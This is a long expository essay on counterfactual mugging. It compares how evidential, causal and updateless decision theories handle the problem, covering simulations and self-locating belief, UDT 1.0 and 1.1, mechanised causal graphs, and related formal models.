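The agent should therefore pay if *r*₁ exceeds *r*₀ by more than 0.01. The difference is close to 1 for an agent that expects to treat heads and tails alike. Such an agent pays for its own benefit, even though it has conditioned on heads and so gives tails a probability of zero. It keeps its $100 in Nesov's game, where no prediction can bring it money after heads. So the symmetric mugging separates EDT from CDT, as Newcomb's problem does, but does not by itself separate updateless agents from updateful ones.

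When the stakes are equal, the agent can expect to respond to heads and tails in the same way. One objection is that it sees different things in the two cases, so its responses need not match. But suppose that two identical twins play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms, one with green walls and the other with blue. Neither thinks the colour affects how they decide, so each can still expect the other to do the same thing. Whether the coin lands heads or tails matters about as little to the agent's decision as the wall colour does to the twins'.

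A subtler reply is that the agent should perhaps ignore what it knows about its way of deciding, and treat paying on one side and refusing on the other as a real possibility. If it used the knowledge that it always maximises expected utility, it might work out that only one choice was possible, and it would have nothing to compare that choice with. But the evidential argument only requires the agent to know that its two answers will match, not what they will be. People are often in this position, as when someone is sure that she would treat two equally good job applicants alike but hasn't decided whether to hire either.

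### Unequal demands

The link is weaker if Omega asks for $100 after heads and $200 after tails. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 on heads or $9,800 on tails, and one that always refuses still gets nothing. But paying $100 no longer guarantees that the agent would have paid $200, so it can't assume its two answers would be the same.

This change does less than intended. An agent that follows EDT will still pay after heads if paying raises the probability of the matching answer by more than 0.01, and after tails if it raises it by more than 0.02. Both demands are small compared with $10,000, and almost anyone who would pay one would pay the other. The evidential reason to pay would disappear only if the two demands differed so much that the agent's answer to one was almost no evidence about its answer to the other. For example, Omega might ask for money after heads and an embarrassing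 confession after tails.

If the sides do differ that much, an agent following EDT refuses on both and gets nothing, while an agent that chooses a whole policy gets the reward either way. The EDT agent loses out however the coin lands, so its loss isn't bad luck. The repaired case therefore counts against EDT, but only for agents whose two answers are nearly unrelated.

### From two sides to one

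Defenders of paying conclude from the symmetric case that an agent should evaluate policies rather than single acts. They argue that for an agent who does this, paying is the natural choice in Nesov's game too, because the coin is fair.

The second step doesn't follow from the first. An agent could evaluate whole policies but count only what each would bring it in the branch it has observed. After heads, its best policy in the symmetric game is to refuse after heads and pay after tails, which is worth $10,000. After tails, its best policy is to refuse after tails and pay after heads. The agent therefore refuses in both cases and gets nothing. To get the $9,900, it must either rank policies from its position before the toss or consider only those that treat the two sides alike. In the symmetric game, considering only those policies leaves a choice between $9,900 and $0. In Nesov's game there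 is only one request to answer, and after heads the choice is between −$100 and $0. An agent can therefore consistently pay in the first game and refuse in the second.

The guarantee depends on the size of the reward after heads. If that reward is *R* dollars and the rest of the symmetric game is unchanged, an agent that always pays gets *R* − 100 on heads and $9,900 on tails. After heads, it is $1 better off than a refuser if *R* is $101 and $1 worse off if *R* is $99. A defender of paying can reasonably ask why a $2 difference should reverse the decision when $9,900 depends on it in the other branch. The refuser will answer that the other branch didn't happen, so they are again disagreeing about how much weight each branch should get.

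Another way to try to guarantee a gain in Nesov's game is to let the agent bet on the coin before the toss. A payer who stakes $5,050 on heads at even odds ends up with 5,050 − 100 = $4,950 after heads and 10,000 − 5,050 = $4,950 after tails. Whatever a refuser bets, a payer can stake $5,050 more on heads and finish $4,950 ahead of the refuser however the coin lands. This gives the agent a good reason, before the toss, to want to be a payer. After heads, though, the agent collects its winnings whether or not it pays Omega, so it would be $100 richer if it refused. Nesov's agent also hears about the game too late to place a bet.

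### When the agent might be the forecast

The other argument is based on how Omega makes its forecast, with the payoffs unchanged. Suppose that on tails Omega runs an exact simulation of the agent, tells it that the coin landed heads, and asks it for $100. If the simulation pays, Omega gives $10,000 to the real agent. An agent that hears the request therefore can't tell whether it is the real agent after heads or the simulation after tails.

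This is uncertainty about self-location, that is, about who, where or when one is. A person could know everything about the world as a whole and still have this uncertainty. Philosophers describe the possibilities as centred worlds. *Against Self-Location* (2024) explains that each pairs a possible world with a "center" such as a place, a time or an observer. *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* (2026) describes a self-locating probability as the rational probability that you are a particular person at a particular time in a particular world.

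Two centres fit what this agent has heard, one in each branch, and the coin is fair, so it gives each a probability of 1/2. If the agent is real, paying costs it $100. If it is the simulation, paying causes Omega to hand over $10,000. An agent that follows CDT and wants the real agent to do well therefore values paying at

1/2 × (−$100) + 1/2 × $10,000 = $4,950.

This value matches the policy's value before the toss, but the agent has reached it by considering only the effects of its act and using all its evidence. Being told "heads" no longer establishes that the coin landed heads, because the simulated agent is told the same thing.

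The obvious objection is that Nesov's agent knows how the coin landed and knows that Omega is honest, whereas this Omega lies to its simulation. A defender can answer that an accurate simulation would be as convinced of heads as the real agent, so nobody facing such a predictor could know what Nesov's agent is supposed to know. That reply is good if Omega predicts by simulation, but Nesov never specified the method, and on this argument the right decision depends on it. An agent that pays for this reason doubts how the coin landed, so its payment doesn't show that anyone who is certain of heads should pay.

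The simulation also needs a reason to care what the real agent receives, since it may stop existing as soon as it answers. Identical copies can want different things. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who share the motto "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Two selfish copies conflict in the same way. Suppose that a copy values each dollar the real agent gets at a fraction *w* of a dollar of its own, and that the simulated payment costs it nothing. Paying is then worth −50 + 5,000*w*, so it should pay if *w* exceeds 0.01. An agent that knew it was in the heads branch had the same threshold for caring about the other branch. Caring about another copy may be easier, though, because if the agent is the simulation, someone actually receives the money.

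In one variation, Omega makes its forecast without simulating anyone, but if the coin lands tails, a friend of the agent creates a simulation that hears a perfect imitation of Omega's request. This simulation has no influence on Omega. An agent following CDT thinks it is equally likely to be real, in which case paying costs $100, or simulated, in which case paying changes nothing. It values paying at −$50 and refuses. An agent following EDT values paying at $4,950, because if the coin landed tails, its payment is evidence that Omega predicted payment. To pay, an EDT agent therefore needs only some doubt about the coin, while a CDT agent needs Omega to base its forecast on the simulation.

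### Two simulations and a bad bargain

Now suppose Omega asks for $101 after heads, offers $100 after tails, and runs two simulations after tails instead of one. Before the toss, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50. An agent that played repeatedly and always paid would lose money over time.

The agent might reason that one copy of it hears the request if the coin landed heads and two copies hear it if the coin landed tails. It gives each of the three the same probability, so it thinks it is twice as likely to be a simulation as to be real. If it assumes that a simulation's payment brings in $100, it values paying at

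2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33.

The agent therefore pays, although the policy loses money on average. The number of simulations has changed its decision without changing what anyone stands to win or lose.

The counting rule is controversial because of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her on two successive days and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. Thirders say that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because they treat the three possible wakings as equally probable. Halfers say 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once. Both camps treat the two tails wakings as equally likely. This follows from a principle that *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* calls Center Indifference, which gives all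 centres in the same world the same prior probability. The paper calls the principle "highly tempting", but argues that, on certain assumptions, it leads to a sceptical threat when the evidence supports a theory on which many centres share exactly that evidence.

The agent facing Omega is in Beauty's position, with one copy on heads and two on tails. How much it values paying depends on how it counts copies and on what it counts as a result of its choice. Suppose Omega picks one of the two simulations at random and acts on its answer. An EDT agent reasons that both simulations will answer as it does, so if the coin landed tails, paying is evidence that Omega will give the full $100. A CDT agent reasons that a simulation has only half a chance of being picked, so a simulation's payment is worth $50 in expectation.

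| Value of paying | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = +$33 | 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101 = −$0.33 |
| Halving | 1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $101 = −$0.50 | 1/2 × $50 − 1/2 × $101 = −$25.50 |

The mistaken $33 comes from thirding with EDT, which counts the single reward twice, once for each simulation. Halving with CDT gives the right advice here but undervalues the reward. If Omega asked for $60 instead of $101, paying would be worth $20 before the toss, but this agent would value it at 1/2 × $50 − 1/2 × $60 = −$5 and refuse. The other two combinations, EDT with halving and CDT with thirding, give the right advice in both cases. Armstrong notes that they generally lead to the same decisions, so an observer can't tell which one someone is using from her decisions. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023)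 analyses generalised forms of these two combinations as alternatives to choosing the best policy ex ante.

CDT with thirding can still fail to choose the best policy in some versions. Suppose Omega gives the $100 only if both simulations pay. An agent that expects to pay assumes that the other simulation will pay too, so the $100 depends on its own payment. It values paying at $33 and pays. An agent that expects to refuse assumes that the other simulation will refuse, so paying would not earn the $100. It values paying at −1/3 × $101, or about −$33.67, and refuses. Neither agent sees a reason to change, but refusing is the best policy.

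### How far causal reasoning can recover the best policy

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate whether this approach works in general. They look for self-locating beliefs under which an agent following CDT could carry out the policy that was best ex ante. Their starting point is a result that Piccione and Rubinstein published in 1997 for problems in which the only things that depend on the agent's policy are exact copies of the agent. In its general form, thirding gives the agent the following probability of being at decision point *s*:

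P(*s*) = expected number of times *s* occurs ÷ expected number of decision points of all kinds.

A policy is acceptable to CDT if an agent that expects to follow it has no causal reason to do anything else. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, with thirding, every policy that is best ex ante is acceptable to CDT.

Most predictors aren't exact copies. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow for "dependants", parts of the world that act with probabilities that depend on the agent's policy, and for each one they define a dependence function that describes the relationship. They first try to replace each dependant with something that simulates the agent and responds to what the simulations do. A predictor in Newcomb's problem who is right 75% of the time, for example, behaves just like one who tosses a coin and then either fills the closed box at random or simulates the agent and fills the box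 if the simulation takes one box. A thirder has a 1/3 probability of being the simulation, so under CDT taking one box is worth

1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

more than taking both.

Simulations can reproduce the dependence function exactly only if it is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. They can approximate any other continuous function as closely as desired, and some sequence of acceptable policies in the approximate problems approaches the best policies in the real one. If the function is differentiable, the simulations need only reproduce how the dependant would respond to small changes in the policy the agent expects to follow. The last method, Generalised Generalised Thirding, uses no simulations. It multiplies the expected number of times each dependant acts by a weight that reflects how strongly the dependant responds to such changes.

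The paper proves the same theorem for the exact replacements, the local ones and Generalised Generalised Thirding. A policy is acceptable to CDT if and only if shifting it towards any action changes its prior expected utility at an initial rate of zero or less. The best policy meets this condition because no shift can improve it. Other policies can meet it too, including some that are the best among nearby policies but not overall, and some that are the worst among nearby policies.

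All of these appear in the game where both simulations have to pay. If the agent pays with probability *p*, the policy's value before the toss is

0.5 × 100*p*² − 0.5 × 101*p* = 50*p*² − 50.5*p*.

Always refusing (*p* = 0) is the best policy, worth $0. Always paying is worth −$0.50, but it is acceptable because paying slightly less often would be worth even less. Paying with probability 0.505 is also acceptable, although it is the worst policy available, worth about −$12.75. Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma between twins, where one twin's behaviour is equivalent to simulating the other three times and usually following the majority. The other twin can acceptably betray her every time, cooperate about 36% of the time (the worst policy), or cooperate about 88% of the time (the best).

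Jessica Taylor showed in a 2016 post, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, that in a simpler setting this kind of condition is necessary but not sufficient for the best policy. (SIA, the self-indication assumption, is another name for thirding.) So CDT with suitable beliefs permits the best policy but can also permit worse ones. When it permits several, the agent needs some other way to choose between them. It could compare their values before the toss, but that would use the ex ante ranking that this approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

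The results also require that the dependants randomise independently each time they act, and that the dependence functions be at least continuous. An Omega that rewarded only agents certain to pay would break the second condition, because an agent that paid with a probability of 99.9% would get nothing. The paper proves that if discontinuous functions are allowed, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief always makes the best policy acceptable to CDT. To count as reasonable, a theory must give some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

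Cooper and colleagues judge which policy is best by its prior expected utility, which they calculate evidentially, by asking what to expect given that the agent has that policy. CDT can rank the policies differently even before the observation, if the forecast is already fixed by then. The paper therefore shows how causal reasoning can agree with a standard that a follower of CDT might reject.

### A predictor that runs no simulation

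Omega might instead deduce the agent's answer from its source code, or be an excellent judge of character. If nothing in Omega's reasoning could believe it was the agent, only the real agent hears the request, and only after heads. The simple simulation argument then gives the agent no reason to pay, because it knows how the coin landed, and under both CDT and EDT it should refuse.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the forecast anyway. If what matters about an entity is how it functions, then a forecast that always matches the agent's choice might count as a copy, even if nobody simulated anything. Generalised Generalised Thirding quantifies this idea. Its main results cover agents that make a single observation, but an appendix extends them to several by considering each observation in turn and holding fixed what the agent would do after the others.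 With this extension, the method also covers Nesov's game.

If Omega predicts both payers and refusers with accuracy *q*, the agent can assign probability 1/2 to being the real agent after heads and 1/2 to being the forecast after tails. If it is the forecast, paying instead of refusing raises the probability of the $10,000 by 2*q* − 1. For this agent, paying then has the same expected advantage over refusing as it had before the toss.

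However, the method doesn't fix the agent's probability of being the forecast. Any decision problem it covers has infinitely many suitable sets of weights. With a perfect predictor, an agent that expects to pay could also give a probability of 2/3 to being the forecast, as long as it assumed that refusing would reduce the chance of the reward only from 1 to 1/2. It would then value paying at 2/3 × 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/3 × $100 = $3,300, so it would still pay. An agent can't simply choose between 1/2 and 2/3 as its probability for an ordinary belief about where it is. The method's probabilities behave more like decision weights, chosen so that an agent deciding one act at a time will follow the ex ante ranking.

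Cooper and colleagues want an agent's beliefs to justify a good policy as well as produce it. Their method shows that paying is compatible with CDT for someone who already thinks that a perfect forecast of her is in some sense her. But it gives no new evidence to someone who is sure that she is a person holding $100 and not a step in Omega's reasoning.

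## Formal rules that choose a policy instead of an action

Yudkowsky wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, but he had no general algorithm for doing so. Several people have since proposed one, at least in outline. Their proposals differ over whether an agent comparing its options should imagine changing a single act, its answer to one observation, or its whole policy.

### The world as a program

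Wei Dai set out the earliest of these rules in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent is a program, S, and the world is a larger program that runs it. The input X contains all the agent's memories and sensory data, and the output Y is its decision. The agent considers what else would be true if S returned Y on input X. Any program that calls S with that input would receive Y, and so would any program that calls a different subroutine whose answers always match those of S. A forecast can therefore depend on the agent's answer even though the answer has no causal influence on it.

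The agent has a list of programs that it cares about, each of which might be the world, and a utility function over the ways they could all run. When it receives X, it follows four steps:

1. Take each possible output Y in turn.
2. Form a probability distribution over the ways the programs would run if S returned Y on input X.
3. Average the utility of those runs using that distribution.
4. Return the output with the highest average.

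In symbols, the agent chooses the Y that maximises

sum over all (*E*₁, *E*₂, …) of P_Y(*E*₁, *E*₂, …) × U(*E*₁, *E*₂, …),

where *E*₁ is a complete history of how the first program runs, *E*₂ a history of the second, and so on. None of the steps removes the worlds that the input rules out. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, its utility function reduces to a utility for each program's run and a fixed weight for each program. These weights act as prior probabilities, and receiving X doesn't change them.

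In Wei Dai's program for the mugging, the agent S starts with $100 and tries to maximise 0.5 times its balance after a heads run plus 0.5 times its balance after a tails run. When S receives the input "heads", its output decides whether it keeps the $100 in the heads run. In the tails run, whether it receives the $10,000 depends on a function that predicts S's answer from its code and the input "heads".

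To value the tails run, the agent has to look inside the prediction function and judge how closely its answer follows that of S. Let *a* be the probability that the function returns "give $100" if S does, and *b* the probability that it returns "give $100" if S refuses. The two outputs are then worth

paying: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000*a*) = 50 + 5,000*a*

refusing: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000*b*) = 100 + 5,000*b*.

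S should pay if *a* exceeds *b* by more than 0.01. The input "heads" identifies which of its possible answers S is now choosing, and that answer matters in both runs.

The rule does not specify where *a* and *b* come from. Wei Dai has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" supply them and calls the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem. He describes the averaging in step 3 as a placeholder until someone solves that problem. Another open problem is how to translate what a person wants from the physical universe into preferences about how programs run.

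### Three rules side by side

LessWrong's reference page on updateless decision theory calls this rule UDT 1.0 and compares it with EDT and with a later correction, UDT 1.1. In the formulas below, U is utility, A the action, O the observation and π a policy.

| Rule | What the agent maximises | Value of paying after heads | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U \| A = *a*, O = *o*] | −$100 | $0 |
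| UDT 1.0 | E[U \| A = *a*] | +$4,950 | $0 |
| UDT 1.1 | E[U \| π], then performs the action that π assigns to *o* | +$4,950 | $0 |

In the formula for UDT 1.0, "A = pay" has to mean that S would return "give $100" on the input "heads", which can be true whichever way the coin lands. If it meant that the agent actually hands over the $100, which happens only after heads in Nesov's game, supposing it would imply that the coin landed heads, and the value of paying would fall from $4,950 back to −$100. Wei Dai's original wording avoids this ambiguity because Y is always the output of S on a particular input.

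UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 give the same result in counterfactual mugging because the agent makes a choice in only one situation. Their results can differ when a payoff depends on the agent's responses to two different observations.

### Why choosing one answer at a time can fail

In an example on LessWrong's page, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ.

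| Choice after heads | Choice after tails | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $20 | $10 | nothing |
| $10 | $20 | nothing |

An agent following UDT 1.1 compares all four policies, adopts the one in the top row and picks $20. An agent following UDT 1.0 that has seen heads chooses only its answer to heads, and has to predict its answer to tails. Suppose it thinks it would pick $10 after tails with probability *p*, whatever it picks now. Picking $10 is worth 10*p* dollars, because its answers match with probability *p* and matching on $10 brings $10 whichever way the coin lands. Picking $20 is worth 20(1 − *p*) dollars. The agent therefore picks $10 if *p* is greater than 2/3. At *p* = 0.8, picking $10 is worth $8 and picking $20 is worth $4.

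If it expects the same of itself after tails, it picks $10 there too, so its pessimistic expectations turn out to be correct. An EDT agent with the same expectations makes the same mistake, even though it takes the observation into account.

One could reply that the agent should expect its two answers to match, as it does in the symmetric mugging. This works here, because an agent that is sure of a match is choosing between $10 and $20. More generally, an agent prefers $10 only if a match is more than twice as likely when it picks $10 as when it picks $20.

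But expecting a match doesn't help in the example Wei Dai himself used in 2010 to expose the fault. Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will choose the same letter, it expects to get nothing from either letter. If it assumes that copy 2 will choose the other letter, it expects $10 from either. It is indifferent in both cases, so it might as well take A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so they get nothing.

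Under UDT 1.1, each copy first ignores its number and considers all four policies. Two of them earn the money: A for copy 1 and B for copy 2, or the reverse. Both copies break the tie in the same way, say by alphabetical order, and then look up the answer for their own number. Copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. UDT 1.0 would also have a tie to break, but its copies choose between letters rather than policies, so breaking the tie in the same way would lead both to the same letter.

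The fault doesn't depend on the tie. Suppose each copy gets $11 if copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, and $10 if they choose the reverse. One policy is now best, but an agent that considers only its own choice of letter still can't easily work out what the other copy would do.

One reader tried to save UDT 1.0 by supposing that its mathematical intuition, the subroutine it uses to draw conclusions, makes copy 1 certain that copy 2 will choose B and copy 2 certain that copy 1 will choose A. Each copy then responds correctly. Nesov objected that this fits the intuition to an answer already known. The subroutine is supposed to be a general method, and nothing in the problem statement would lead such a method to conclude with certainty that copy 2 chooses B.

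A commenter on Wei Dai's 2009 post had already proposed something close to the repair. The commenter imagined that the creator of S had enough time and computing power to write a table of the best output for every input S might receive. S should then return the entry for its actual input. Such a table is a policy, and following it means paying Omega, because the creator would have wanted the entry for "heads" to be "give $100". Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory.

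Choosing a policy instead of an action makes the search much larger. With two actions and *n* possible observations there are 2ⁿ policies, so 20 observations give more than a million. UDT 1.1 is therefore better understood as a definition of the right choice than as a procedure anyone could carry out in full.

### Two changes, neither enough alone

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli show in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that an EDT agent has to make two changes to follow UDT 1.0. One is to ignore what it has seen. The formula for UDT 1.0 suggests only this change, because it looks like the formula for EDT with a term deleted.

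A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. A mechanised graph adds a node for each variable's mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the agent's decision is its decision rule, which is the same as its policy when the agent makes only one decision. An accurate predictor's forecast depends on this rule, so the graph has arrows from the rule to both the forecast and the decision.

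In a graph of counterfactual mugging, the coin, the decision and the forecast all have arrows to the payoff. Another arrow runs from the coin to the decision, because the agent sees how the coin landed. The agent's rule can therefore affect its payoff both through the payment on heads and through the forecast on tails. An agent using the graph must choose whether to vary its decision or its rule, and whether to hold the coin fixed at heads.

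| Advantage of paying over refusing | Coin held at heads | Coin left open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent varies its decision | −$100 | −$100 |
| The agent varies its rule | −$100 | +$4,950 |

An agent that varies only its decision still refuses to pay if it leaves the coin open. In an evidential calculation, supposing that it pays implies heads, because it can pay only after heads. A causal calculation holds the forecast fixed and values paying at −$50. An agent that varies its rule but holds the coin at heads also refuses, because the forecast changes with the rule but earns it nothing after heads. An agent pays only if it both leaves the coin open and varies its rule.

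MacDermott and colleagues also conclude, using the transparent boxes, that an agent that wants to act as it would have committed itself to act must both choose its decision rule and stop conditioning on what it sees. They find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a rule while still conditioning gives different results from choosing an act.

This is consistent with UDT 1.0, under which the agent drops the observation and pays. The output of S on the input "heads" is one entry in the agent's decision rule, so an agent that chooses this output is already varying part of its rule. The same is true of functional decision theory as Yudkowsky and Soares present it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that choosing only the entry for the current observation differs from conditioning on that observation.

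The two changes also affect which evidence an agent would use from the same complete and accurate records of other players. An agent following EDT would look only at players who saw heads, and would find that those who paid finished $100 worse off than those who refused. An updateless agent would group all players by their rule, including those whose coin landed tails, and would find that those whose rule was to pay gained $4,950 on average, while those whose rule was to refuse gained nothing.

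### The separate question about causes

An agent can be updateless or not whether it reasons causally or evidentially. MacDermott and colleagues combine these two distinctions and add a third kind of reasoning, which they call functional, to get six theories. A functional agent uses a graph whose arrows can also represent logical connections, so changing its rule also changes the rule of an exact copy. The table gives the theories' verdicts for the transparent boxes and for a prisoner's dilemma against an identical twin, and its last column comes from the same formulas.

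| Theory | Transparent boxes, both full | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Take both | Cooperate | Refuse |
| CDT | Take both | Defect | Refuse |
| Updateful functional | Take both | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless EDT | Take one | Cooperate | Pay |
| Updateless CDT | Take one | Defect | Pay, if the rule causes the forecast |
| Updateless functional | Take one | Cooperate | Pay |

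In the twin game, neither player observes anything before acting, so being updateless makes no difference. Whether the agent cooperates depends on whether it treats its twin's choice as changing with its own.

The condition on updateless CDT can matter a great deal. Soares and Fallenstein give a variant of their blackmail case in which the researcher bases his forecast on a copy of the agent's original source code, taken before the agent could modify itself. An agent that ranks policies by their causal effects treats that copy's behaviour as outside its control, so it pays the $100 million, as an ordinary CDT agent would. Like Son of CDT, it would also refuse to pay Omega if the forecast came from such a copy.

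Writers disagree about which kind of reasoning UDT uses. LessWrong's page classifies it as closer to EDT and quotes Nate Soares's recollection that Wei Dai hopes for an approach based on a form of evidential conditioning. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to classify UDT as functional, partly because it seems to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. They add that neither UDT nor functional decision theory has a full formal definition, which makes the comparison hard to settle.

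They do see a practical advantage in updateless EDT, because an agent could learn the statistics it needs by observing other agents and their rules. Updateless CDT would require an experiment that assigned rules to agents at random. Nobody has yet explained, even in principle, how an agent could learn the logical connections that functional reasoning requires.

### Every policy in a table

Much of this machinery is unnecessary if someone has already worked out what each policy would lead to. *SUDT*, whose title stands for Simple Updateless Decision Theory, lists everything that such a problem needs:

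- a set of possible worlds, with a probability for each;
- a set of situations in which the agent might have to act, and the actions available in each;
- a function that gives the outcome of following each policy in each world;
- a utility for each outcome.

The agent adopts the policy with the highest expected utility. Nesov's problem has two worlds with probability 0.5 each, one situation (Omega asks for money after heads) and two actions. The outcome function assigns paying −$100 in the heads world and +$10,000 in the tails world, and assigns refusing $0 in both, so the agent pays.

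The post uses a harsher version, in which the coin has a one in a thousand chance of landing heads. It has landed heads, and Omega asks the agent to choose between H, which will bring about a wonderful future, and T, which will destroy the world. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have destroyed the world if it had predicted H and brought about the wonderful future if it had predicted T. A policy of choosing T therefore has a 99.9% chance of a good outcome, compared with 0.1% for H, so the agent chooses T even though it knows that the coin landed heads and that the world will end.

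As the post acknowledges, this setup hides why anyone would object. The model does not record which world the agent has found itself in, and the agent uses its observation only to look up an action after it has chosen a policy. The calculation therefore gives someone who refuses to pay no new reason to do so. Anyone who accepts the setup has already accepted that a rational agent follows the policy that was best according to its prior.

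A variation involves a million people who share the same goal. If the same biased coin lands heads, Omega asks all of them to choose, and the outcome is good only if everyone chooses H. If it lands tails, Omega asks one person at random, who must choose T. Someone who is asked can be about 99.9% sure that the coin landed heads, because on tails Omega would probably have asked somebody else. Yet if everyone's policy is to choose T, they succeed 99.9% of the time, and if everyone's policy is to choose H, they succeed 0.1% of the time.

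This case also shows the advantage of UDT 1.1. Suppose a person expects all the others to choose H. If she chooses H too, the chance of success is one in a thousand. If she alone would choose T, success requires the coin to land tails and Omega to ask her, which has a probability of about one in a million. If she chooses her answer separately, she therefore picks H, and so does everyone else who reasons this way.

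One reader objected that the post's answer to the mugging came from the utilities it chose, because someone who cared only about her own world would choose H after heads. The author replied that a decision theory takes preferences as given and does not have to judge them, but conceded that the reader had found a gap in the argument.

Such preferences change with the observation, so the rule tells an agent to pay only if the rule uses utilities that stay the same after heads, as Meacham's first rule does. Wei Dai, who also commented on the post, said he was "not totally sure" that UDT handled counterfactual mugging correctly, because two copies of a selfish person each care more about themselves, whereas two copies of a UDT agent have the same preferences.

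### The problem as a game for one player

Game theorists usually represent decisions that unfold over time as a tree. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) proposes a tree with a single player. At some nodes chance selects the branch, and at others the player does. Each path ends in a payoff. Nodes that the player can't tell apart belong to the same information set, and the player must use the same strategy at all of them. The player may randomize separately at each node, and the solution is the strategy with the highest expected payoff.

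To represent Nesov's problem, the tree needs a decision node for Omega's forecast. Chance first selects heads or tails. On heads, the player pays and loses $100 or refuses and loses nothing. On tails, Omega's simulation of the player faces the same two options, which now lead to $10,000 and $0. The two decision nodes form one information set. If the player pays with probability *p* at each of them, the strategy is worth

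0.5 × (−100*p*) + 0.5 × 10,000*p* = 4,950*p*,

so the player should always pay.

This calculation doesn't use the probability that the player is at one node rather than the other, so it avoids the dispute between halfers and thirders. The absent-minded driver problem has the same kind of tree, with both junctions in one information set. Wei Dai's example with two copies can also be modeled this way if a single player decides for both copies and each number has its own information set.

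The mugging tree nevertheless differs from Nesov's story, because an information set normally represents ignorance and Nesov's agent knows that the coin landed heads. Read literally, the tree describes an agent that might be a simulation, and such an agent can have good reason to pay without being updateless. The information set could instead mean only that the same strategy applies at both nodes, whatever the player knows. The tree then describes the right problem, but the reason for paying comes from the instruction to choose the best overall strategy, which a refuser rejects. cousin_it notes that some people accept the extra node, while others feel that it raises confusing questions about what an observation is.

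### A recent claim of optimality

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proves that what he calls personal decision theory is best as measured by the average utility a population would enjoy if a policy-maker could get everyone to follow a given theory. He complains that philosophers often call one theory better than another without saying how they measure performance.

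Under his definitions, a follower of CDT chooses the act that would be best on average if everyone in the population did it, while a follower of personal decision theory chooses the act that would be best for her. Suppose that smoking would make 60% of people better off and the other 40% worse off. If everyone follows CDT and knows these figures, they all smoke, and 60% get the better result. If everyone instead follows personal decision theory and knows how smoking would affect them, only the 60% smoke, and everyone gets the better result.

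Sjölander proves that no theory does better than personal decision theory under two assumptions. One is that people have correct beliefs about whatever their theory requires them to know. The other is that a person's decision theory affects her utility only through the act she chooses.

His result does not cover decisions made after an outcome is known. Each person in the model makes a single choice between two acts, and the definitions of the theories contain no term for an observation. He discusses Newcomb's problem in its usual form, with a closed box, but the second assumption fails there. If the predictor can detect which theory someone follows, that theory affects the contents of the box as well as the choice. The theorem then does not apply, and the best theory depends on how strongly the theory someone follows affects the prediction. With $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 at stake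 in the other, CDT does better than EDT only if switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability of a two-boxing prediction by less than 0.001.

Counterfactual mugging violates the second assumption in the same way, because the $10,000 depends on the forecast and the agent does nothing on tails. Sjölander's measure could still be applied to it. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing a theory that recommends paying, instead of one that recommends refusing, raises the probability that Omega predicts payment. The average gain is

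0.5 × 10,000Δ − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000Δ − 50 dollars,

which is positive if Δ is greater than 0.01. So this measure favours payers whenever the predictor is even slightly responsive. But it averages over everyone, including people whose coin landed tails, and a refuser would count only those who have seen heads.

### What the rules take as given

These models give the same answer to Nesov's problem because each starts with a prior, a list of possible observations, and a way to tell what follows from adopting a policy.

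| Model | Prior | Possible observations | What follows from a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai's programs | Weights on the programs the agent cares about | Inputs to S | The mathematical intuition subroutine |
| *SUDT* | A probability for each world | The list of situations | The outcome function |
| Game tree | Probabilities at the chance nodes | Information sets | The branches, including those after the predictor's node |
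| Mechanised graph | Probabilities for the coin and other outside variables | Variables with arrows into the decision | Arrows leading from the decision rule |

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that they take the sets of available actions and observations as given. The choice of observations can change which policy is best. An agent's real input includes the time, the room and the wording of the request as well as the word "heads". Suppose Omega forecasts how the agent would respond to a request made at noon, but after heads it makes the request at one o'clock. If the agent's policy can distinguish the two inputs, the best policy is to pay at noon and refuse at one, which earns $10,000 on tails and loses nothing on heads. The agent has a reason to pay at one only if both requests count as the same observation, or if the forecast also depends on what the agent would do at one.

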